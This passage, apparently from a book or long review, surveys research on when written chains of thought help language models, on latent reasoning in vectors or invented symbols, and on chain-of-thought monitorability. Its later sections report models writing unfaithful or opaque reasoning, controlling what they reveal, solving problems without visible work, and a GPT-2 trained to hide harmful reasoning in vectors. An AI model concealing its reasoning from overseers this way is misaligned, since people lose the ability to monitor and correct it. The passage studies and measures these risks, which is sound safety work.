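Filler placed before the question did not help, and very long filler was less useful. Brauer and colleagues also report that Ryan Greenblatt found similar effects in commercial models. In one case, 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require connecting three facts.

To find out what the models were doing at the filler dots, Brauer and colleagues translated the hidden states there into the tokens they most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first number appeared in the early dots, the second appeared later, and their sum appeared just before the answer. The researchers also copied what the model had stored at the dots from one set of equations into another. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the answer to the other problem. The model was therefore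 using what it had stored, although most of the changed answers were simply wrong.

With written steps, each intermediate number appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it down. With dots, the hidden states looked more like the model's usual calculation spread over more positions. The comparison covers only one task, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim it proves the model uses two different methods.

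A model that uses dots has not externalised anything, because neither the model nor a person can recover a number from the dots. To find out how much the words contribute, researchers should therefore compare written steps with the same amount of filler as well as with an immediate answer. If a model gets 30% of answers right immediately, 60% with filler and 90% with written steps, only half of the improvement depends on what it wrote.

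Filler tokens, such as dots, may be a faster alternative to written steps. If software adds them in advance, the model can process them all at once, whereas it has to produce written steps one token at a time. Filler could therefore be worth using for a task that splits into parallel parts, even when a full chain of thought would take too long.

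## When written steps hurt, and training a model to leave them out

Written steps sometimes make a language model's answers worse. In the rule for writing, the chance of success with writing, $p_w$, is then lower than the chance without it, $p_0$. The agent should leave the steps out even if they take no time, unless someone else will read them or the agent will need them again.

It would be useful to know in advance which tasks models do worse at when they write out their steps. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues, including Thomas Griffiths, looked for such tasks in psychology, because people also do worse at some tasks when they put their thinking into words. They chose six and tested language models on them with and without written steps.

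### Three tasks that words make harder

The best-known effect of this kind is verbal overshadowing. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a face and told some of them to describe it. Those who did were worse at recognising it afterwards. Researchers have found the same effect with other things that are hard to put into words, but not with logic problems or with spoken statements, which are easy to repeat. "Brown eyes and short dark hair" fits many people, so someone who relies on those words may neglect the details that distinguish one face from another.

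In the version for models, the model sees a face and then must pick the same person from five other pictures. Liu and colleagues made 500 such problems with an image generator. Everyone in a problem has the same race, gender, age group and eye colour, and hair of the same length, colour and type. A description of only these features therefore can't help the model identify the right picture.

Another task uses an artificial grammar, a small network of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Every route through the network spells a string that belongs to the grammar. For example, a simple grammar might require a T, then any number of Xs, then a V. TXV and TXXXV would belong to it, but TXPV would not. People who have studied such strings can often tell which new ones belong without being able to explain how. In some studies, though not all, they do worse if they try to put the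 rules into words.

Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars. For each one, they showed the model 15 strings that belonged and asked whether each of 44 new strings did too, for a total of 4,400 problems. Half of the new strings belonged to the grammar, and the other half had one wrong letter.

In the third task, the model has to learn which of two categories each of ten vehicles belongs to. It goes through the list, guesses each category and finds out whether it was right, and repeats this until it gets the whole list right or has made 15 passes. One feature of the vehicles predicts the category 80% of the time. The licence plate always predicts it, because each vehicle has its own. People who try to explain the categories tend to look for a general rule, so they learn the exceptions more slowly.

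The table gives results for four of the models. In each cell, the first number is without written steps and the second is with them.

| Model | Strings judged correctly | Faces recognised | Passes needed to learn the vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 |
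| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% → 62.0% | 66.0% → 54.6% | – |

Guessing would get 50% of the strings right, so GPT-4o lost more than half of its advantage over chance when it wrote out steps. It also did worse with steps on simpler grammars. Asking it to explore several lines of reasoning and choose among them helped by only about two percentage points. Of the nine models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse on the strings.

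The largest difference Liu and colleagues report is 36 points. On 440 of the string problems, GPT-4o got 94% right by answering immediately, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 57.7%. But these are different models, and the researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the difference the reasoning caused.

The results for faces look like verbal overshadowing, but the cause can't be quite the same. Participants in the 1990 experiment had to remember the face, and describing it may have interfered with the memory. The model still has the original picture in its context window when it answers, so its words can't have damaged a memory of it. The model may have relied on a description that fitted all five candidates, but that can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy fell by similar amounts in an easier version where the candidates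 did not have to fit the same description.

Words were adequate for the vehicle task, since a licence plate and a category are easy to write down and the right answers from earlier passes were already in the context window. But when GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it never got more than about eight vehicles in ten right, the score it would get by following the 80% rule. When the researchers told it firmly to match licence plates, it did as well with written steps as without them. So the steps hurt because of what the model used them for, and better instructions solved the problem.

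### Where people and models differ

On the other three tasks, written steps did not consistently make the models worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between people and models.

One task was to spot contradictions between statements such as "If the kettle is on, the water always gets hot" and "The kettle is on, but the water isn't getting hot". People are more likely to miss a contradiction if they first have to explain how both statements could be true. The people in the original study had no training in logic, whereas the models had seen a great deal of it in their training data. On one set of these problems, written steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 56% to 82%, but lowered that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate of the three without them, from 73% to 68%.

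In a second task, two cups have different shapes and one contains some water. The task is to judge how much water the other needs so that the water in both reaches the rim at the same angle of tilt. People do better if they imagine tilting the cups than if they reason in words. Writing out steps did not significantly change any model's performance. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because models have no experience of handling cups, and so have no better method that reasoning in words could replace.

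The remaining task was to choose the best of four apartments. In the original study, people saw 48 statements about the apartments for four seconds each. Those who then thought about the choice did worse than those who spent the time on something unrelated. The models had 320 statements, but could look back at all of them. When the best apartment was moderately better than the next, written steps raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 62% to 72%. Llama 3.1 70B's rate fell from 44% to 5%, but this was because it often gave no answer after reasoning.

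These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may instead have changed the tasks too much when adapting them for models. For example, the cup task became multiple choice because the models couldn't draw a water level. The researchers suggest repeating the apartment task with an agent with limited memory. If written steps then made the agent's choices worse, that would support the idea that people do badly because they can't remember all the statements.

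Looking at human failures was still a good way to find failures in models. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without written steps. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results, and none showed as large an average drop in accuracy from written steps as their own 50 did. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because their 50 results come from only six tasks, and results on the same task tend to be similar. But a designer who knows that a task is hard for people to do in words has a good reason to test whether written steps hurt a model on it.

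### The wrong medium or too many words

The models in these experiments date from 2024, but research from 2026 shows that newer ones still have some of the same difficulties. Written steps can go wrong because words are badly suited to the material, as they are to faces, or because the reasoning goes on for too long. If words are the problem, the agent should answer immediately or use another medium, such as a drawing, but if the reasoning is too long, it should write less. Researchers can tell which problem it is by varying the length, because a short chain of thought should be better than none if the only problem is length.

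Vision is the clearest case where language is the wrong medium for thinking. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 problems that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols.

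A second set of visual problems suggests why. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models. Of these, 53% were errors in seeing what was in the picture, such as mistaking one object for another, 41% were failures to infer what the picture implied, and only 5% were errors in abstract reasoning. If a model has mistaken a mug for a bowl, careful reasoning about the bowl is unlikely to correct the mistake. But Kelly and colleagues found that reasoning brought small gains on visual problems, whereas Liu and colleagues found losses with faces.

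Reasoning for too long seems to be more of a problem in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. The most complex set, HiToM, includes questions about beliefs within beliefs, such as where Anna thinks that Ben thinks that Carol thinks the keys are. OpenAI's o3 got 84% of these questions right on its lowest reasoning setting and 69% on its highest. On the two simpler sets, the setting made almost no difference.

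Moderate amounts of written reasoning helped, so words themselves are not the obstacle here. DeepSeek-V3, which usually answers without a long chain of thought, improved from 66.5% to 72.3% on HiToM when the researchers asked it to think step by step. Qwen3-8B got 56% right with its reasoning mode off and 48% with it on, but it got 71% when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

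However, the way Gong and colleagues ran the tests may have exaggerated the harm. Where they could, they limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens. English prose typically has four or five characters per token, so a response would reach that limit at about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the range where DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on HiToM were concentrated. Some of these responses may have been cut off before the model gave an answer. Forcing a model to answer at 1,500 tokens would prevent this, even if further reasoning would have done no harm. Harder questions also tend to produce longer responses, so a high error rate among long responses doesn't by itself show that length caused the mistakes.

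Some results don't fit either explanation. In Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, open models had to answer questions about the letters in a string, for example whether it was a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions. Tokens are badly suited to this because they hide individual letters. Gemma4-31B receives "undeclared" as "unde", "cl" and "ared", and counted eleven letters in it instead of ten. But when Qwen3.6-27B looked for palindromes, the effect of reasoning depended on the prompt:

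| Solved examples in the prompt | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Tokens hide the letters in the same way whether or not the prompt includes examples, so this can't explain why reasoning helped in the first row and hurt in the others. With four examples, nearly all the extra mistakes came from the model rejecting real palindromes. Larni and colleagues conjecture that reasoning adds unhelpful variation when a model can already do a task well, but they note that switching on the reasoning mode also changes the format of the prompt. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning made almost no difference on the palindromes and three other easy tasks.

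So the effect of written steps can depend on the model and the prompt as well as the task, and it can also differ between questions of the same kind. On the hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly both with and without reasoning, another 49 only with reasoning, and 39 only without it. An agent that always picked the right mode would have answered 146 correctly, compared with 107 for always reasoning and 97 for never reasoning. Some of this difference is probably luck, but it gives designers a reason to want models that decide whether to reason on each question.

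### Rewarding steps that help

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, tried to train models to do this. Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason, and the researchers based their method on the value of computation. They give each chain of thought a reward for making the right answer more likely, and subtract a penalty for its length:

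$$R(z)=\log\pi(y\mid x,z)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,\ell(z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the right answer and $z$ is the chain of thought. $\pi(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability that the model gives the right answer after writing the chain, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives it immediately. $\ell(z)$ is the number of tokens in the chain, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. The model supplies both probabilities itself, so the method doesn't need a second model to judge the reasoning.

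Suppose the penalty is 0.005 per token, so a 60-token chain loses 0.3. On a hard question, the chain raises the probability of the right answer from 25% to 90%. The logarithm of the probability rises by 1.28, so the reward after the penalty is 0.98. On an easy question, the chain raises the probability from 90% to 99%. The logarithm rises by only 0.10, so the reward is −0.20, and the model would have done better to answer immediately.

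De Sabbata and colleagues report a penalty of 0.1 per token, which can't be right if it applies to the raw token count. A chain of 146 tokens, the average length in one of their experiments, would lose 14.6. Raising the probability of the right answer from 25% to 100% adds only 1.39, so the chain would be worthwhile only if the right answer's initial probability was less than one in two million. They say they chose the penalty to be similar in size to the benefit. They presumably also rescaled the length or the benefit, but they don't explain how.

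The training works as follows:

1. The model writes four chains of thought for each question. At first, the prompt contains worked examples to show it how.
2. A program calculates the reward for each chain.
3. The program keeps the chains whose reward is above the average for that question. It can also discard any chain that led to a wrong answer.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on the chains that remain.
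5. The new model writes the next set of chains, and the process repeats.

De Sabbata and colleagues did this five times. They used 4,096 questions, split equally among school science, common sense, arithmetic word problems and logical deduction.

Because of step 3, the training teaches the model which chain to write but not whether to write one, a consequence they don't discuss. The probability of answering correctly without any chain is the same for all four chains, so it doesn't affect which ones are above average. On the easy question, suppose all four chains have negative rewards, between −0.1 and −0.4. The program will still keep the best of them and train the model to write more like it. Griffiths and colleagues' formula for the value of computation has the same gap.

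### How much shorter the reasoning became

De Sabbata and colleagues compared their method with three others. In the first, the model saw some examples and answered immediately. In the second, it saw some worked examples and wrote out steps before answering. The third, a standard method called STaR, trains a model on chains of steps that led to the right answer, whatever their length. The scores are rescaled accuracies, averaged over the four kinds of question.

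| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: score | Tokens written | Llama-3.1-8B: score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 33.5% | 0 | 45.8% | 0 |
| Written steps after worked examples | 34.8% | 262 | 56.4% | 254 |
| STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 61.9% | 215 |
| Rational metareasoning | 50.1% | 171 | 63.5% | 146 |

Rational metareasoning shortened the chains by 23% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger one, compared with STaR. The scores have margins of error of nearly two percentage points, so the method may not have improved accuracy, but it clearly didn't reduce it on these questions.

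A model could achieve this by writing less on every question, so the researchers also compared how much it wrote on easy and hard ones. They called a question easy if the model could answer it correctly without any steps. After the new training, the smaller model wrote 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% fewer after STaR. For the larger model, both figures were 36%, so it learned to write less overall but did not get better at saving its steps for hard questions.

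On the common-sense questions, the larger model scored 66.4% when it answered immediately and 67.2% after training with rational metareasoning, which is no real difference. Yet the trained model still wrote an average of 93 tokens per question, as we would expect if the training compares chains only with one another. Without further training, the same model scored only 60.4% when it wrote steps after seeing worked examples, so those steps hurt. De Sabbata and colleagues note that an analysis of more than 100 papers also found that written steps help mainly with mathematics and logic.

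They also tested the models on a broad set of exam questions not used in training. The smaller model scored 29.5%, compared with 27.0% after STaR, and wrote 36% less. The larger model wrote 28% less but scored 36.4%, compared with 40.2% after STaR. Neither difference in score is certain, because the margins of error are again large, but the larger model's lower score suggests that a model may learn to leave out steps it needs on unfamiliar questions. In the smaller model, at least, the training shortened reasoning about physics and engineering less than reasoning about questions that mainly required recall.

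The method also needs a right answer for every training question, which isn't available for many of the things people ask agents to do. De Sabbata and colleagues tested it only on small models, and on questions that a model can answer without using other programs. They penalized only length, and they point out that an agent that searches the web or runs code would need a penalty for those actions too. The reward also gives no credit for steps that would be useful only to a person checking the answer, so it discourages the model from writing them.

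### Budgets, predictions and clocks

In 2025, Arora and Zanette tried to shorten the long chains of reasoning that models write about mathematics by adding a length penalty to the reward for correct answers. Users of some commercial models can set a budget for reasoning, but a fixed budget can't suit every task. Gong and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B did best with a limit of 2,000 tokens on HiToM and 1,000 on one of the simpler sets of questions.

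One solution is to estimate a token budget for each problem from its complexity. According to *How should LLM agents spend their test time compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this can reduce the number of tokens with only a slight loss of accuracy. The post also describes BudgetThinker, which inserts special tokens as the model reasons to show how much of its budget remains. The user can then give the same model a larger or smaller budget, and the model is good at keeping to it, but someone still has to decide what the budget should be.

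*ZIP-RC*, a method from 2026, comes closer to reconsidering the value of computation as the model writes. A language model's vocabulary includes some entries that the model never uses. ZIP-RC trains the model to use the scores for these entries to predict, at each token, how good its final answer will be and how many more tokens it will write. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the scores anyway. Software can then stop attempts that don't seem worth finishing. But to work out whether the rest of a chain is worth writing, the software would also need to know how good the answer would be if the model stopped now.

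All these methods measure reasoning in tokens rather than in the seconds a user waits. In *Interoception*, a student project at Stanford University, Singh set out to train a model to pace its reasoning to a time limit. The task is a number game called Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 46 from 3, 7 and 25. Extra thinking helps in this game because a player can try more combinations.

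The difference between tokens and seconds matters when the hardware changes. A model trained with a fixed penalty per token would keep writing the same short chains on a faster chip, like the one Manohararajah and Thangarasa are designing. Its designers would have to retrain it with a lower penalty to use the extra speed.

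## Reasoning in words or in vectors

A model that writes fewer tokens still has to put each remaining step into words. In latent reasoning, the model instead passes hidden states from one step to the next. These are vectors, or lists of numbers, and can hold far more detail than words.

### How much a token can carry

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 65,536 bits, as much as nearly 4,000 tokens. Researchers often cite this kind of difference as an argument for reasoning without words. *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes text as a narrow channel that models must pass their results through at every step.

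The comparison exaggerates the loss, because 65,536 bits is only the hidden state's storage capacity. A model computes its hidden state from the text it has read, so the state can't hold more information than that text contains, and a 60-token question contains at most about 1,000 bits. Many of the stored bits also make no practical difference, since a tiny change in one number rarely affects what the model does next.

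After a model chooses a token, later positions still have some access, through attention, to the hidden states behind it. Only a result that has to return to the model's first layer must fit into tokens, and it can take up several. A whole number below 10,000, such as 2,082, needs just 13.3 bits. Words are more limiting for things that have no short description, such as a face or a chess position in which several moves look equally promising.

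Most tokens carry much less than 16.6 bits. A token that the model predicted with 90% probability carries only 0.15 bits. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* that most tokens in a chain of thought are there to make the text fluent, yet the model uses almost as much computation on each of them as on the few that require real planning.

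### How Coconut works

Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut to avoid this waste. Its input combines the vectors for tokens with the model's own final hidden states:

$$E_t=[e(x_1),\dots,e(x_i),\,h_i,\,h_{i+1},\dots,h_{t-1}]$$

Here $E_t$ is the input up to position $t$, $e(x)$ is the vector for token $x$, and $h_i$ is the final hidden state at position $i$. The token $x_i$ is a marker that starts the latent reasoning. To answer a question, the system takes these steps:

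1. The software puts the start marker after the question.
2. The model processes the text, and its final hidden state at the marker becomes the next input.
3. The model processes that input and passes on its new final hidden state in the same way, for a fixed number of steps.
4. The software adds an end marker, and the model writes its answer in words.

An ordinary model has never received its own final hidden state as an input, so Hao and colleagues train it in stages. They start with complete written chains of thought. Next they replace the first written step with one or more vectors, then the first two steps, and so on. At every stage, the model learns to predict the remaining steps and the answer. The training doesn't reward it for reproducing the deleted words, so the vectors can hold any information that helps with those predictions.

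Hao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with logic puzzles called ProsQA. A puzzle might state that every dax is a wug, every wug is a fep and every dax is a blick, and ask what else a dax must be. The model has to find a path of up to six links through many such statements, some of which lead nowhere. When it wrote out its steps, it often invented links or followed a path to the wrong place. Its answers became more accurate as vectors replaced more of the written steps.

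Hao and colleagues explain this by claiming that a vector can hold several paths at once. A written step names one link, so a model that picks the wrong one has to continue from there or go back. A vector might represent several possible links, which the model could narrow down over the following steps. Computer scientists call this breadth-first search. Hao and colleagues looked for it by interrupting the latent reasoning after different numbers of steps and making the model continue in words.

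The claim has theoretical support. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) cites a proof that the number of latent steps needed to check for a route through a network grows in proportion to the network's size, whereas the number of written steps would grow with its square. But the proof shows only that suitable parameters exist. The experiment doesn't settle whether GPT-2 learned to search in this way, because a model about to write a word also assigns probabilities to several possible next steps, and it may be unsure which path is right without exploring them all.

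### Whether the answer depends on the vectors

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, examined what the vectors in models like Coconut contain. They found that a simple mathematical transformation could turn the vectors into close approximations of the hidden states a model has when it writes out the same steps. They conclude that the vectors are compressed versions of written reasoning.

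They then changed the vectors to see how often the answer changed:

| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Delete all the vectors | 10.7% |
| Adjust an early vector to make the right answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Replace the vectors with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace a written chain of thought with one from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the vectors guide the model's reasoning. The second row shows that a vector can influence the answer, but the researchers chose that adjustment for its effect. The other rows suggest that the models seldom relied on their vectors, since about nine answers in ten stayed the same without them. There is much stronger evidence that the written chain is part of the calculation, because changing it nearly always changed the answer. A vector can contain a readable trace of a step that the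 model doesn't use.

### Planning in vectors

*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PLaT, a system that separates planning from writing. A planner produces a series of vectors, each computed from the question and the vectors before it. A decoder can turn each vector into up to eight tokens of text. This text never goes back into the planner, so a person can inspect the plan without affecting it. The system stops once the decoder has written an answer, so it can use more vectors for harder problems.

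The researchers compared PLaT with written steps, Coconut and CODI. CODI trains a model to give the right answer while matching its hidden states to those of a teacher that writes out its steps (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). The table gives results on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, for Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| Method | 1B: right on one attempt | 1B: right at least once in 128 | 3B: right on one attempt | 3B: right at least once in 128 |
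|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 50.0% | 93.2% | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| Coconut | 27.5% | 58.1% | 28.4% | 75.9% |
| CODI | 54.6% | 72.4% | 57.2% | 83.2% |
| PLaT | 36.2% | 80.6% | 39.9% | 84.8% |

PLaT did worse than written steps in every column. Over 128 attempts at a problem, it was more likely than CODI to find the right answer at least once, but this helps only if something else can pick out that answer. With the smaller model, CODI beat written steps on single attempts. The test may have favoured CODI slightly, because the software chose each word partly at random, and one bad word early in a written chain can make the later steps wrong. With the larger model, CODI scored lower than written steps, by less than two points on these problems and by more than five on a version with harder numbers.

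The latent methods were faster. In a separate test with GPT-2, the model ran through its layers an average of 25.6 times per question with written steps, 12.8 times with PLaT and 6 times with Coconut or CODI. This took 350 milliseconds with written steps, about 240 with PLaT or CODI, and 101 with Coconut.

Fan and colleagues report that earlier latent methods don't match written steps on mathematics in models with more than a billion parameters, and that the gap widens as models grow. One reason they give is that vectors can stop representing a meaningful calculation if training doesn't tie them to particular steps. Their system, LOTUS, reserves a block of positions for each step and passes all the blocks through the model together several times. During training, each position has to predict a particular token of a written solution.

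With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, LOTUS came within one percentage point of the accuracy of written steps on GSM8K. Its reasoning was 2.5 times as fast as writing the steps as bare equations and 6.9 times as fast as writing them as ordinary sentences. It also put some probability on valid steps that differed from those in its training data. So vectors can work about as well as words on problems of this kind, but the researchers achieved this by tying each vector closely to a word. School arithmetic also needs only a few steps, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

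A latent method can do well without such close supervision. In *Latent Thought Flow*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a model to favour series of vectors that lead to good answers with little computation. They report that the method outperformed reasoning in written steps in their tests.

### Chains of invented symbols

A model can also give up words without giving up tokens. In *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026), a model learns to reason in 64 new symbols that mean nothing at first. The training works as follows:

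1. The researchers insert random symbols between a written chain of thought and its answer.
2. The model learns to produce the answer without direct access to the written chain. Anything it uses from the chain has to reach it through the hidden states at the symbols.
3. The researchers remove the written chain, and the model learns to produce symbols from the question alone, followed by the answer.
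4. They repeat the process for three rounds in total, with the model's own symbols in place of the random ones.
5. In a final stage, another model scores the answers, and training rewards strings of symbols that lead to good ones.

The table compares this with a model that had similar training but wrote its steps in words. Both are versions of Qwen3-8B, and the token counts include the answer.

| Test | Score with words | Tokens | Score with symbols | Tokens |
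|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

The model did nearly as well with symbols as with words on each test, and used far fewer tokens. But the AIME result is less impressive than it looks, because the model was probably still working out much of the solution in words as part of its answer. It could use at most 128 symbols per question, so more than 3,300 of its 3,438 tokens must have been ordinary text.

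The order of the symbols mattered. Shuffling them reduced the score on MATH-500 from about 91% to 83%, and shuffling parts of a written chain of thought reduced it from 93% to 82%. With identical filler tokens in place of the symbols, the model scored only 79%, although it had less training in how to use the filler tokens.

These results also count against the idea that models are held back by how little information words carry. Each symbol is one of 64 and carries at most 6 bits, so a full chain of 128 carries at most 768 bits, about 1% of the nominal capacity of a single hidden state. A channel narrower than English was enough for most of these problems. But the answer may not depend on the symbols alone, because the model can also use the hidden states at their positions when it writes the answer.

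### What words offer the model

Words protect a calculation from small errors. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model stores a carried 4 as a number in its hidden state, and each step adds an error of 0.1. After six steps the number is 4.6, which is closer to 5 than to 4. If the model writes "4" at each step, it starts from exactly 4 every time. Chang and colleagues describe choosing a token as moving the hidden state to the nearest of a fixed set of points.

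This rounding also removes uncertainty that might have been useful, which is why Hao and colleagues prefer vectors for search. A model can still express uncertainty in words, for example by writing that it has two routes to check, but this takes more tokens and becomes impractical with hundreds of possibilities.

Models also learn a great deal about how one written step follows from another, because they train on an enormous amount of human text, including textbooks and worked solutions. No comparable collection of reasoning in vectors exists. Coconut, CODI, LOTUS and the invented symbols all depend on written chains during training, though the finished systems can run without them.

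Other systems can use written steps too. A calculator can check "347 × 6 = 2,082", and a different language model can continue from it. Generally, only the model that produced a vector, or a system trained to interpret it, can use it. Yu and colleagues describe research on agents that exchange hidden states without converting them into words and back. This could be worthwhile for agents designed to work together, but it would not help a person understand what they were doing.

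### The reader as a listener

When a model writes a chain of thought, the answer depends on how the model itself understands the text. A person who reads the same text is like someone overhearing a conversation, so a distortion that is small for the model can be large for the person.

*人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports that Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noticed words such as "craft", "vantage" and "illusions" becoming much more common in leading models' chains of thought as training went on. Schoen estimates that these words had roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and were otherwise too vague to interpret. Schoen thinks models develop a shorthand, as people do in notes on their phones, because nothing in the training requires this text to remain standard English.

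Asking the model what it meant doesn't work well. According to the article, a model asked in a chat why it kept saying "illusions" will reply that it never used the word. The earlier chain of thought may no longer be in its context window, in which case it can't see what it wrote.

Schoen's estimate is one reader's judgement, and some of the odd words may not help the model either. But the explanation fits how developers train models. Even without a penalty for length, a reward for right answers does not train the model to explain its reasoning clearly.

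In the rule for deciding when to write, the term $A$ stands for the value of the text to other readers. For a person checking a model's work, we could estimate it as

$$A = e\,d\,g - r$$

where $e$ is the chance that the model has made a mistake, $d$ is the chance that the reader finds it in the text, $g$ is the value of finding it, and $r$ is the cost of reading. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time, finding a mistake is worth 5, and reading costs 0.05. If the reader finds 40% of the mistakes, the text is worth 0.15 to them. A shorter chain might halve the cost of reading but leave out so much that the reader finds only 10% of the mistakes. It would then be worth 0.025, so the saved time would not make up for the missed mistakes.

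### Whether the words show what drove the answer

A chain of thought can be clear and still be misleading. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2025 which found that models leave out information that influenced them, or give plausible reasons that they did not use. This is compatible with the finding that replacing a written chain changed 95% of answers, because a model can depend heavily on what it wrote without having written down everything that affected it.

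The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Even an incomplete chain of thought can contribute to this if it reveals some problems that the answer would not. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods. They acknowledged that this monitoring would miss some misbehaviour, and warned that developers could lose the ability to do it through the way they build and train models.

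By late 2026 there was evidence that this was happening. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

One of these properties is how much a model needs to write. If a model can't solve a problem without written steps, a reader can expect to find at least some of the important steps in the text. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take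 such a student up to six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found a similar figure using a wider range of tasks. It estimates that Astra, without writing any steps, can complete half of the tasks that take people between 15 and 40 minutes. The true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly every task in the test. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

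OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text in general, and that some changes to their design also improve this ability. Developers can't easily avoid the first effect, because better prediction is a central aim of training.

The other property is how much a model can control what appears in its reasoning. AISI found that newer models are better at following instructions about what to leave out, though they struggle over tens of thousands of words. It saw this only when researchers gave explicit instructions, and doesn't know how often it happens in ordinary use. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. OpenAI calls the two properties imperfect measures of monitorability,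 but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

OpenAI's tests of Astra support this. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the model's documentation describes a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its chain of thought compared with earlier models. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI's explanation is that Astra writes out its reasoning less often, which the company did not intend. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak.

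AISI still considers monitoring chains of thought valuable, and a model that can do 40 minutes of work without writing may still need to write during a longer task. But a reader has less reason than before to assume that an important step will appear in the text.

### Reading the vectors instead

If models reason in vectors, people may be able to learn something directly from the vectors. Ramjee trained a version of GPT-2 with Coconut's method on short stories about moral choices. In some cases, the model learned to replace harmful reasoning with vectors and still give an acceptable answer, so the answer alone did not distinguish these cases from ordinary ones. A simple statistical classifier could do so with 89% accuracy using only the first vector. Its accuracy fell to 58% by the sixth vector, compared with 50% for guessing.

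This is encouraging, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Ramjee deliberately trained the difference into it. The classifier also needed thousands of labelled examples and could detect only what it was trained to detect, whereas someone reading a chain of thought can notice a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

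## Notes and stores outside the context window

A model can use its results only while they are in its context window, whether it reasons in words or in vectors. An agent that will need a result next week has to save it in an external store. People can then read and correct what it saved, but the agent has to find the result again and decide whether to trust it.

### Why an agent moves text out of its window

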